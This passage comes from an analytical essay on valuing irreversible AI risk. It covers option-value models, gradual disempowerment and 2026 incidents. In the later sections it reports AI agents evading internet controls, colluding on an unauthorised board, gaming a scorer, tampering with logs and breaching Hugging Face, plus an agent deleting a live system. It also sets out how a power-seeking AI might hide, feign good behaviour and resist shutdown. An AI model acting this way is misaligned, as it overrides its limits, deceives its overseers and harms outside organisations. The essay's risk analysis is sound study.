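Write θ for what the system yields in the next period, and E for an average weighted by probability. Not deploying yields zero. Then

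quasi-option value = E[max(0, θ)] − max(0, E[θ])

The first term is the value of waiting if people learn θ before they choose, and the second is its value if they know only the average. Here the difference is 80 − 20 = 60. It can never be negative, because people can ignore what they learn.

A planner who ignores what she could learn by waiting values deployment at 30 and waiting at 20, so she deploys. If she charges irreversible deployment 60 for the choice it closes off, its value falls to −30 and she waits. If she instead counts the learning, waiting is worth 80 and beats deployment by the same 50. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule that a business should make an irreversible investment only when delaying it would cost more than the information is expected to be worth. Here the delay costs 10 and the information is worth 60.

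Quasi-option value doesn't measure the size of the catastrophe. Suppose the dangerous system would cause a loss of 40,000 instead of 300. Nobody would then deploy without information, so waiting without information is worth zero, while waiting with information is still worth 80. Quasi-option value is now 80 and stays there however large the loss becomes. The larger loss instead lowers the value of irreversible deployment, to −7,910. A planner doesn't need an exact figure for the loss. At these odds, informed waiting beats irreversible deployment whenever the possible loss exceeds 50, so she needs only a lower bound on the loss, as Shulman and Thornley did for their budget.

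The damage tally after the first period is zero in all four rows, even if the company has irreversibly deployed a dangerous system and nobody can now prevent the loss of 300. At that point, reversible and irreversible deployment both show 10 earned and no harm done, although reversible deployment was worth 60 more when the company made its choice. The tally will eventually reach 300 in the bad case, but too late to inform the decision to deploy.

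Businesses use a closely related idea called real options. A firm that can build a factory, but doesn't have to build it yet, holds something like a financial option, which is a right to buy without an obligation. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the value of an opportunity that a firm can postpone with its value if the firm must act now or never. In the example, the difference is 80 − 30 = 50. Their measure subtracts the first payment, which the firm gives up by waiting, while quasi-option value leaves it out. Fisher (1997) examined how the two measures are related in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole, which is also 50 here. It is therefore important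 to check which quantity an author means by "option value".

### If people learn by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, include irreversibility in a model of how fast an economy should adopt AI. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to roll back language models even after they are clearly harming learning. People learn about the danger only over time, and each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming.

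A sector should switch when

αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) − (α − δ)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The bracket is a stuck sector's total loss from then on, which equals the output it would have had from the old technology, plus the damage δ, minus what the new technology still produces. ρ is the discount rate, and g<sub>O</sub> and g<sub>N</sub> are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

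Every term in the condition is in units of output, so the condition is a full monetary valuation in which η represents irreversibility. If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector can't switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and because the distant future becomes so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison.

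Private firms would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedy is a tax on each sector that uses the technology before any disaster, equal to μλη(δ − γ)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>), where γ is the part of the damage that firms already take into account. This comes close to putting a price on irreversibility, since the tax rises in proportion to η. At the start of their example, for a sector where the damage is four times output and firms count half of it, the tax is about 71 per cent of the sector's output if growth is 2.6 per cent, but five times output if growth is 3.8 per cent. The tax rises so much because the formula divides by the gap between the discount rate, 4 per cent, and the growth rate, which shrinks from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2. The size of the tax would therefore depend on tenths of a percentage point in the regulator's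 forecast of long-run growth.

Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their results. They assume a unit of damage cancels a unit of output at a constant rate, and they note that this may not hold for existential risk. The model can therefore price being stuck with a harmful technology, but it doesn't resolve the objections to pricing extinction or permanent disempowerment. It also assumes that the planner is still in charge after the disaster and withdraws the technology wherever she can.

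### If people learn only by deploying

The economist Joshua Gans disputes the assumption that people learn about AI's harms simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" because it implies that researchers could discover the harms without anyone using the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, gives misinformation and disruption to education as harms that are hard to assess that way. In Gans's two-period model, people learn by adopting AI. If AI is harmful, the probability that they find out in the first period equals the scale of adoption, so it is zero if no one adopts AI.

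When adoption is reversible, this gives even a pessimist a reason to adopt. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, would do harm of 3 if it is harmful, and next period counts for 0.9 of this one. Without learning, a planner should adopt only if the chance of harm is below a third. If she learns by adopting and can withdraw, Gans's payoffs justify adoption up to a chance of about 49 per cent, because one bad period is the price of finding out. (The January 2024 draft prints a formula with a higher cut-off, but it has a minus sign where the payoffs give a plus.)

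Irreversibility makes the effect of the prospect of learning on first-period adoption depend on what the planner believed beforehand. The table gives Gans's results. An "optimist" is a planner who would adopt AI on its average payoff alone.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By adopting | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist who isn't too pessimistic |
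| By waiting | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

If information in the worked example comes only from deploying, waiting is worth 20, down from the 80 it was worth when it brought information. Irreversible deployment is worth 30, so it beats waiting by 10. That margin is just the first payment. What the company learns by deploying adds nothing to the value, because the information arrives after the company has given up the power to use it.

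Partial deployment does let the company use what it learns. Suppose it irreversibly deploys a fraction x of the system, losses are proportional to x, and, as in Gans's model, a dangerous system is detected with probability x. The plan is worth 20 + 70x − 60x², which peaks at about 40 when the company deploys 58 per cent. If a 10 per cent pilot were certain to reveal any danger, it would be worth 75, nearly as much as informed waiting. This is a strong argument for small trials of technologies whose harm depends on how widely people use them.

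Loss of control may not work like that. If a single copy of a dangerous system could escape and cause the full loss of 300, the 10 per cent pilot would be worth only 21, barely better than waiting without learning anything. Gans is mostly concerned with other harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. He writes that worries about catastrophe mainly concern artificial general intelligence rather than the prediction tools of the time. He shows that delay needs a plan for learning something, but not that a pilot would be a safe way to learn about an AI takeover.

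In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) also urged governments to make AI adoption more reversible. In the example, if only deploying all at once would reveal the danger, a reliable off-switch raises the value of the best choice from 30 to 90, a gain of 60. If waiting would also reveal the danger, the gain is only 10. So people who most doubt that laboratory tests can reveal the danger should be willing to pay the most for a way to shut systems down.

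### What a delay would have to achieve

More recent models allow for both ways of learning. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a firm that can scale a technology up but never back down, and that may care too little about harm to others. They favor a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in. They prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, however the firm learns. Going slowly today, they write, "delivers the option value of halting tomorrow". In their notation, breaching the cap carries an infinite charge, so a model built on payments can include an outright prohibition, but only by setting a price that nobody could pay.

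Waiting can also make a technology safer if someone does safety work in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how productive that work has to be. The catastrophe in this model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan takes the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose worked example gives a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the most advanced company develops AI at full speed for 18 months. Gan wants to keep the monthly risk below roughly 1 per cent without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months, after which a rival might catch up.

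At the end of the period, the unprotected risk is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity that fits the group's judgements. The company cannot meet both limits if the true productivity is below 57 per cent of that figure. One way to meet them is to do only safety research at first, then repeat the original course of development while using the company's growing stock of computers to continue the safety work. At the lowest productivity for which this policy works, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services.

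Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so the 8 per cent is no more reliable than the judgements behind it. The model is still useful because it shows what an advocate of delay has to believe. Gan also reports the risk and the lost services separately, so a reader can see how much the policy would reduce services without having to accept any value placed on human control.

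### Precaution can be irreversible too

The 1974 argument favours waiting because waiting keeps both choices open, but a precaution can also close off choices. Charles Kolstad made this point about greenhouse gases in the 1990s. A society can't easily take back its emissions, and it can't recover money spent on pollution-control equipment that later proves unnecessary. The prospect of better information is therefore a reason to hold back on both emissions and equipment. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed in a 1997 paper on global warming that the chance to learn doesn't always justify cutting emissions more today.

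The original result holds most clearly for all-or-nothing choices like the one in the example. It can fail when people choose how much to do and the benefits don't rise in a straight line. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to calculate the value of waiting, but the calculation may not favour waiting.

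One drawback of delaying AI is that people die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and argues that superintelligent AI might prevent most of those deaths. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

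Few people would accept that gamble, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it when waiting can reduce the risk. Once he allows for progress in safety, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. But he counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. His simple test also compares years of life, so a future in which everyone lives for 1,400 years under AI systems they can't direct would pass it. Bostrom's argument does show that a pause also causes irreversible losses, because people die while they wait. A valuation that counts the futures closed off by deployment as a cost must also count those deaths as a cost of delay.

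The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has tried to turn these considerations into rules. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he attacked strong versions of the precautionary principle, which holds that regulators should act against a possible harm before they have proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on states' duties to regulate AI, describes how critics of AI safety laws now use the charge that the principle is "paralyzing". The charge is that if every option carries some risk, a rule against taking risks forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

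In a 2006 article, "Irreversible and Catastrophic", Sunstein proposed two narrower precautionary principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, which is Arrow and Fisher's argument in legal form. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people often underestimate the expected cost of enormous losses and politicians put off measures whose benefits are far away. The second principle could justify precautions against an AI catastrophe even if nobody expected to learn more about the risk later.

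In a later article, Sunstein observed that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He therefore distinguished two meanings that matter for policy: the loss of flexibility, which option value captures, and the loss of something unique, such as an endangered species, that no amount of anything else can replace. Permanent disempowerment would be irreversible in both senses. Quasi-option value can account for the lost flexibility, but Raz and Anderson's points about goods that money can't measure still apply to the loss of self-government.

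### The probabilities behind the sums

The figure of 60 in the worked example assumes a 20 per cent chance of danger. If that chance is p, irreversible deployment beats informed waiting when 300p is less than 10, or p is below about 3.3 per cent. Estimates of AI risk can easily fall on either side of that threshold. If the possible loss were 30,000, the threshold would be 1 in 3,000, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show whether the true risk is above or below it. Someone who believes the risk is 5 per cent doesn't need a more precise estimate, since waiting is better at either size of loss. But two people who disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 can't settle the matter by calculating option values.

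Some writers express irreversibility as a probability instead of a dollar amount. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines it as the probability of a permanent existential outcome, given that a catastrophe has begun. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and one catastrophe in five would be permanent, this route contributes 2 per cent to existential risk. The paper warns against judging a policy by the conditional probability alone. Suppose a policy halves the chance of catastrophe by preventing only recoverable ones. The chance that a remaining catastrophe is permanent then rises from one in five to two in five, although the overall existential risk is still 2 per cent and people suffer half as many disasters. The paper also says that anyone who claims a loss would be irreversible should explain why realistic ways of recovering would not be available. This requirement is useful,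 and it is easy to overlook when the loss is given as a single dollar figure.

### An option that nobody can use

An option is valuable only to someone who can exercise it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, repeats a warning from the management literature that a series of decisions is a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act and a meaningful choice to make later. Governments that "wait and see" about AI often assume they will have both.

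The worked example can include this doubt. Let a be the chance that people discover a dangerous system during the wait, and c the chance that they then stop its deployment. Waiting is worth 20 + 60ac, so it beats irreversible deployment only if ac is more than one sixth. A test that catches half of all dangerous systems doesn't justify waiting if governments or companies would act on the result only three times in ten.

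Competition between companies could make c very small. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence and finds that firms may deploy early even when the risk makes their expected payoff negative. Warning shots (disasters that stop short of ending humanity) don't deter them, because the winner still takes everything. Tan calculates how much liability each firm would have to bear before waiting became worthwhile again. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Carlsmith's hope that people will correct course after early failures depends on someone being able to stop, but in these models no single firm gains by acting on the information it receives.

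The AI system could also remove the option. Gans treats reversibility as a fixed property of adoption, and Acemoglu and Lensman treat it as a matter of chance. Carlsmith argues that a power-seeking system has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down. Let s be the chance that the off-switch works on a dangerous system. Deployment with that switch is worth 30 + 60s, so it beats informed waiting only if s is above five sixths. Engineers can't measure s by testing the switch on safe systems, because those systems don't resist it. If they think s is close to 1 when it is close to 0, they will value a deployment at close to 90 when it is worth close to 30.

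Someone could add an entry for lost options to the damage tally, much as accountants set money aside for a lawsuit that a company will probably lose. The entry would require a probability, a price for the possible loss and a forecast of whether anyone could still act on new information. Adding it would turn the tally into a full monetary valuation, even if they still called it "damage". Unlike a count of harm already done, such a valuation can in principle include irreversibility, as Acemoglu and Lensman's η does.

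The valuation also has to come before people lose control. Once they have permanently lost the power to choose, new information can't improve their choices, so their quasi-option value is zero. An analyst who started after that would count no loss of option value, and might still count little damage.

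## Can people lose control of AI while measured damage stays small?

Carlsmith's contrast between passive and active harm helps explain how people could lose control of an AI system before it has done much damage. Nuclear contamination, he writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, "isn't trying to not get cleaned up". A crew that clears a tenth of a contaminated field in a month can expect to clear the next tenth in about another month. A capable system that seeks power could respond to people trying to stop it by moving, hiding or making itself useful to someone who will protect it. The damage so far is then a poor guide to how hard the system will be to stop, because that depends on what it does next.

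Carlsmith places pathogens and computer viruses in between. They spread by copying themselves, so they get harder to stop, but they don't plan. He thinks an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory is a better comparison than a plane crash for a power-seeking AI system. Suppose one infected worker goes home, and the number of people infected doubles every three days. After a week, about five people carry the virus, possibly without any of them being ill, and health officials could end the outbreak by isolating a few households. After a month there are about 1,000 cases, and after two months about a million. Measured damage in the first week would be close to zero, even though acting then would achieve the most.

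### Why a dangerous system might do little damage

A system that plans could also deliberately keep damage small. Open attempts to gain power invite correction, so behaving well while people can still shut it down would help a system keep its influence. Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misjudge this and get caught, producing the warning shots he describes. But he expects fewer of them as systems get better at predicting what people will notice, even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem. Developers can also hide the problem by accident, because penalising a system whenever they catch it lying may only teach it to lie without being detected.

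A year without visible damage is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose engineers think there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is dangerous. If a dangerous system would have a 50 per cent chance of causing visible damage in its first year, a year without any should lower their estimate to about 11 per cent. If a dangerous system would usually delay, so that the chance was only 10 per cent, the same year should lower their estimate only to about 18 per cent.

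An AI system can gain power without causing damage. Carlsmith notes that a system's main route to power could be peaceful, such as "providing economically valuable goods and services". If an AI system ran warehouses better than its rivals, customers would pay for it and its owners would give it more warehouses to run. Every sale would add to GDP. People would be worse off only if the system later used its position against them and they could no longer do without it.

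None of this makes a quiet takeover likely. The system would have to hide from companies, governments and perhaps other AI systems looking for signs of trouble, and data centres are hard to hide. Carlsmith thinks human correction may well be enough to avert catastrophe. He points out that people have held back from some technologies, including human cloning, and that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. But this kind of correction depends on people seeing that something has gone wrong, as they could with the nuclear accidents.

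### Growth while influence falls

People could also lose control without any AI system hiding or plotting. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways this might happen. He expects machine learning to get better at reaching goals people can measure than goals they can't. It might increase someone's wealth on paper without increasing their real control over resources, or cut reported crime without preventing crime. Companies and governments make decisions using these numbers, which can keep improving while people slowly lose control of what the numbers are supposed to measure.

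Christiano's other story ends more suddenly. Training produces some systems that try to expand their own influence, and these spread because they perform well. Then, during a war or a natural disaster, many automated systems fail at once and people can't recover. The damage is eventually enormous, but society has become fragile long before that. In the first story there may never be a moment of obvious damage, and the numbers people rely on to spot trouble, including dollar totals, are part of what goes wrong.

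In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a reason why such a change could be permanent. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to dismiss it. Over time, he said, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the slow version in detail. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Companies therefore have to pay workers and please customers, who are mostly the same people. Citizens also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But the paper argues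 that the need for human labour matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

If AI does most work better and more cheaply, the need for human labor disappears. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose to one that doesn't, so managers delegate more, even reluctantly. As wages shrink, households have less to spend, and businesses pay less attention to what households want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes the same process as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational. This can happen without anyone choosing the overall result or any AI system seeking power.

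Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy, perhaps through shares or government payments, but direct a shrinking part of the economy. The economy might "appear to be thriving by traditional metrics" while a growing part of it serves purposes unrelated to people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

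An invented example shows what this would do to a measure based on output.

| Years from now | Total output | Share of spending that people direct | Spending that people direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 20 | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| 40 | 500 | 25% | 125 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 5% | 75 |

Output grows fifteenfold. People also get richer for the first 40 years, because their share falls more slowly than the economy grows. The amount they can spend doesn't fall below its starting level until some point in the last 20 years, and by the end they direct a twentieth of the economy. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages similarly rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

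Cutler and Summers measured the output lost to Covid-19 against a forecast of ordinary growth. An analyst who did the same here would find a gain instead of a loss, and the gain would grow as people's influence fell. If a government restricted AI in year 40 to give people back some influence, output would fall, and the analyst could count that fall as damage even though the restriction was a remedy.

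Lost output is a sensible measure of the damage from a closed port or a power cut. It is misleading when whatever weakens people's influence also makes the economy grow, because the harm then appears as a gain. A full monetary valuation could correct this by subtracting a price for lost influence, but somebody would first have to notice the loss and find a way to price it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The paper allows that this might happen while people remain numerous and prosperous.

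### Would owners, voters and courts keep their influence?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of an automated economy even if they own shares in its companies. They borrow an example from the researcher Beren Millidge: the English landed aristocracy owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the old sources of wealth isn't enough when new ones grow quickly. But it applies less well to people who hold shares in AI companies, because they would own the new source. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that owners could oversee AI labour that works too fast, and on too large a scale, for anyone to follow. This is a better argument, because shareholders who can't tell what a company is doing have little control over it, even if it pays them large dividends.

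Another response is to share the money that automation brings in. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a corporate legal form for AI agents and considers the objection that this form would speed up gradual disempowerment. The paper argues that someone will receive the returns from automating human labour in any case, and that governments can redistribute them, especially to people who lose their jobs. It recommends political remedies for other kinds of disempowerment.

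Kulveit and colleagues think that redistribution moves the problem to the relationship between citizens and their government. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to care whether they can work and will cooperate. If it instead taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income, it needs its citizens less and can threaten to stop the payments. They compare such governments to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenues and can often ignore their citizens.

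*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes from the same comparison that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after the people who would benefit. It overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Correcting this makes the comparison more relevant here, because Saudi citizens have high average incomes but very little say in how their country is run, which a measure of income would miss. Norway has both large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, but its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, which supports the advice to act early. However, Norway still depends on its citizens' work, unlike a fully automated state.

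Elections and courts could also restrain an automated economy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions influence each other. A state can regulate companies, and companies can lobby the state. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes. The researchers also note that every government so far has relied on officials, police and soldiers who could refuse an order. If AI systems do those jobs, elections might continue while politicians depend on AI to advise them, draft laws and even explain what existing laws mean.

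These replies show how each safeguard could fail, but not that all of them will. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They list partial measures, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a company or country that adopts them gives up money that a less careful one can collect.

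### Would the losses show up eventually?

If people went hungry or died, a damage tally would record it. Kulveit and colleagues would agree, since absolute disempowerment involves such losses. The disagreement is over whether the losses would show up in the tally while people could still act on them.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh explains how they might come too late. She builds on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which arrive as one abrupt event, and accumulative risks, which weaken connected systems until a shock makes them collapse. Vredenburgh's example is banking before the financial crisis of 2008. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the shortfalls never became failures that would have prompted stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell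 too low.

She also shows how a precautionary rule can fail if regulators apply it to one decision at a time. Each new use of AI adds very little risk and brings an obvious benefit, so regulators approve each one, even though the uses may be dangerous together. A dollar threshold has the same weakness if regulators apply it to single incidents. Carlsmith's collective total avoids part of this problem, but it still leaves out risk that has not yet turned into damage.

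Others doubt that people would stay passive for so long. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for containing only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise, vote and fight over new technologies, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, if people expect powerful AI, their reactions could cause a social upheaval before the technology arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". He expects AI's future to branch, reverse or change suddenly, rather than worsen steadily as in the gradual scenarios.

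This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is the default outcome. But Jedlička offers his historical comparisons mainly to illustrate recurring patterns, and they don't show who would win the conflicts he predicts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which people don't revolt, because automation makes houses and food cheaper, most displaced workers get generous severance or new gig work, and resistance seems pointless. Which scenario is more plausible depends a lot on whether the disruption comes before the benefits.

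If Jedlička is right, a damage tally would rise early, partly because strikes, boycotts and bans reduce output. That part of the rise would be misleading, because the lost output would count as damage even where these actions kept people in control, while a population that gave in quietly would have no such losses.

A few researchers have tried to measure AI's influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million users' conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But users gave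 higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a valuation based on what people choose or say they would pay for could count this harm as a benefit.

The study calls this situational disempowerment and distinguishes it from the more permanent and widespread kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. For example, a user who lets Claude write a difficult message to a friend can still write the next one herself. The paper conjectures that competition could link the two kinds. If teams of people and AI produce work that reflects human values less well but outcompete people working alone, more of the economy and culture will drift away from those values.

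There is some evidence that people inside organisations can lose control of AI while measured damage stays small. *Signals in the Noise* reports interviews with 14 experts, who described how human oversight weakens as AI agents prove useful. Operators check the work less carefully, lose track of what the agents have done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Productivity may rise throughout. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that investigators should watch the operators as well as the agents.

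### The breach at Hugging Face

*Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) noted that nobody could test its methods on real incidents of lost control "because none have been confirmed". A month later, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was an unreleased one for internal research, running with reduced safeguards.

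*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's request. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to METR figures reported in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the board carried more than 70,000 messages and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

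The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI confirmed this when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke the login credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

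According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI reported that the agents also made limited use of four accounts on outside services. The behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, the news site CyberScoop reported. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several cases of models exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, which the company missed or didn't act on. Someone watching only for large financial losses would also have missed these signs.

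Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what the breach cost. Hugging Face had to investigate and secure its systems, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists plans for tighter network protections, regular security tests, closer monitoring and centralised incident response. All of this costs money, but METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices without payment, so a tally based on invoices would leave that work out. There is also no sign that the agents set out to cause harm. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

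Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It could not reliably direct the agents, and for several days it didn't know what they had done, which fits part of the EU code's wording. But it could still stop them once it knew, so the breach falls well short of the 2025 safety report's definition, which requires no clear path to regaining control. OpenAI also says the guardrails it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a tool that could have caught the problem but hadn't applied it to these tests.

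The evidence has some gaps. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, so the outside review did not focus on the earlier warning signs. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt writes that agents tried to tamper with logs. Faked records make it harder to tell what the agents did. They would also make the damage harder to estimate, since assessors would depend on many of the same records.

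### Anthropic's tests and a 13-hour outage

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had also breached three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up wrongly. The earliest test was in April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. No estimate of the cost seems to be public in this case either.

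The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, to learn what "motives" produced the behaviour and how training gave rise to them. A company could answer those questions even if the incident caused no monetary damage.

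An AI agent can also cause disruption without breaking into anything. *Signals in the Noise* describes how, in December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, and the service was down for 13 hours. The agent had a legitimate task and the access it needed, so its operators had handed over more control than they realised. The outage probably did more immediate harm to customers than the Hugging Face breach, but the service was restored, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent resisted the repair.

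### A costly failure that people could reverse

OpenAI (2026) named the security company CrowdStrike among its outside advisers on the Hugging Face breach. CrowdStrike caused a much more expensive failure on 19 July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update to its security software. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

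The usual cost estimate for the outage, $5.4 billion, comes from the insurance firm Parametrix. It covers only direct losses to the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Even so, it is far larger than any plausible figure for the Hugging Face breach. At that estimate, it would take about 185 such outages to reach Carlsmith's trillion dollars.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Staff then had to repair many computers by hand, which was slow, but the harm was passive in Carlsmith's sense because the faulty file did nothing to stop them. People knew within hours which company was responsible, and they knew how to fix the problem. About ten days after the outage, the company said that around 99 per cent of its Windows installations were running again.

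The table sorts these cases by how much damage people could measure and whether they could regain control. "Large" means billions of dollars or more.

| | People kept or regained control | People could not regain control |
|---|---|---|
| **Small measured damage** | Hugging Face breach; breaches in Anthropic's tests | No confirmed case. Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would belong here |
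| **Large measured damage** | CrowdStrike outage; Covid-19 | No confirmed case. The disempowerment in Carlsmith's fifth premise would belong here if it were violent |

The two breaches are in the top row provisionally, because their costs are unpublished. A later estimate might reach millions of dollars, about a thousandth of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage.

The left-hand column shows that large damage and failures of control can occur separately. The CrowdStrike outage cost billions, although no system acted against the people repairing it. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without their operator's knowledge, apparently at little cost. Ranking the two by damage would put the outage far ahead, even though the breach reveals much more about whether people can direct their AI systems.

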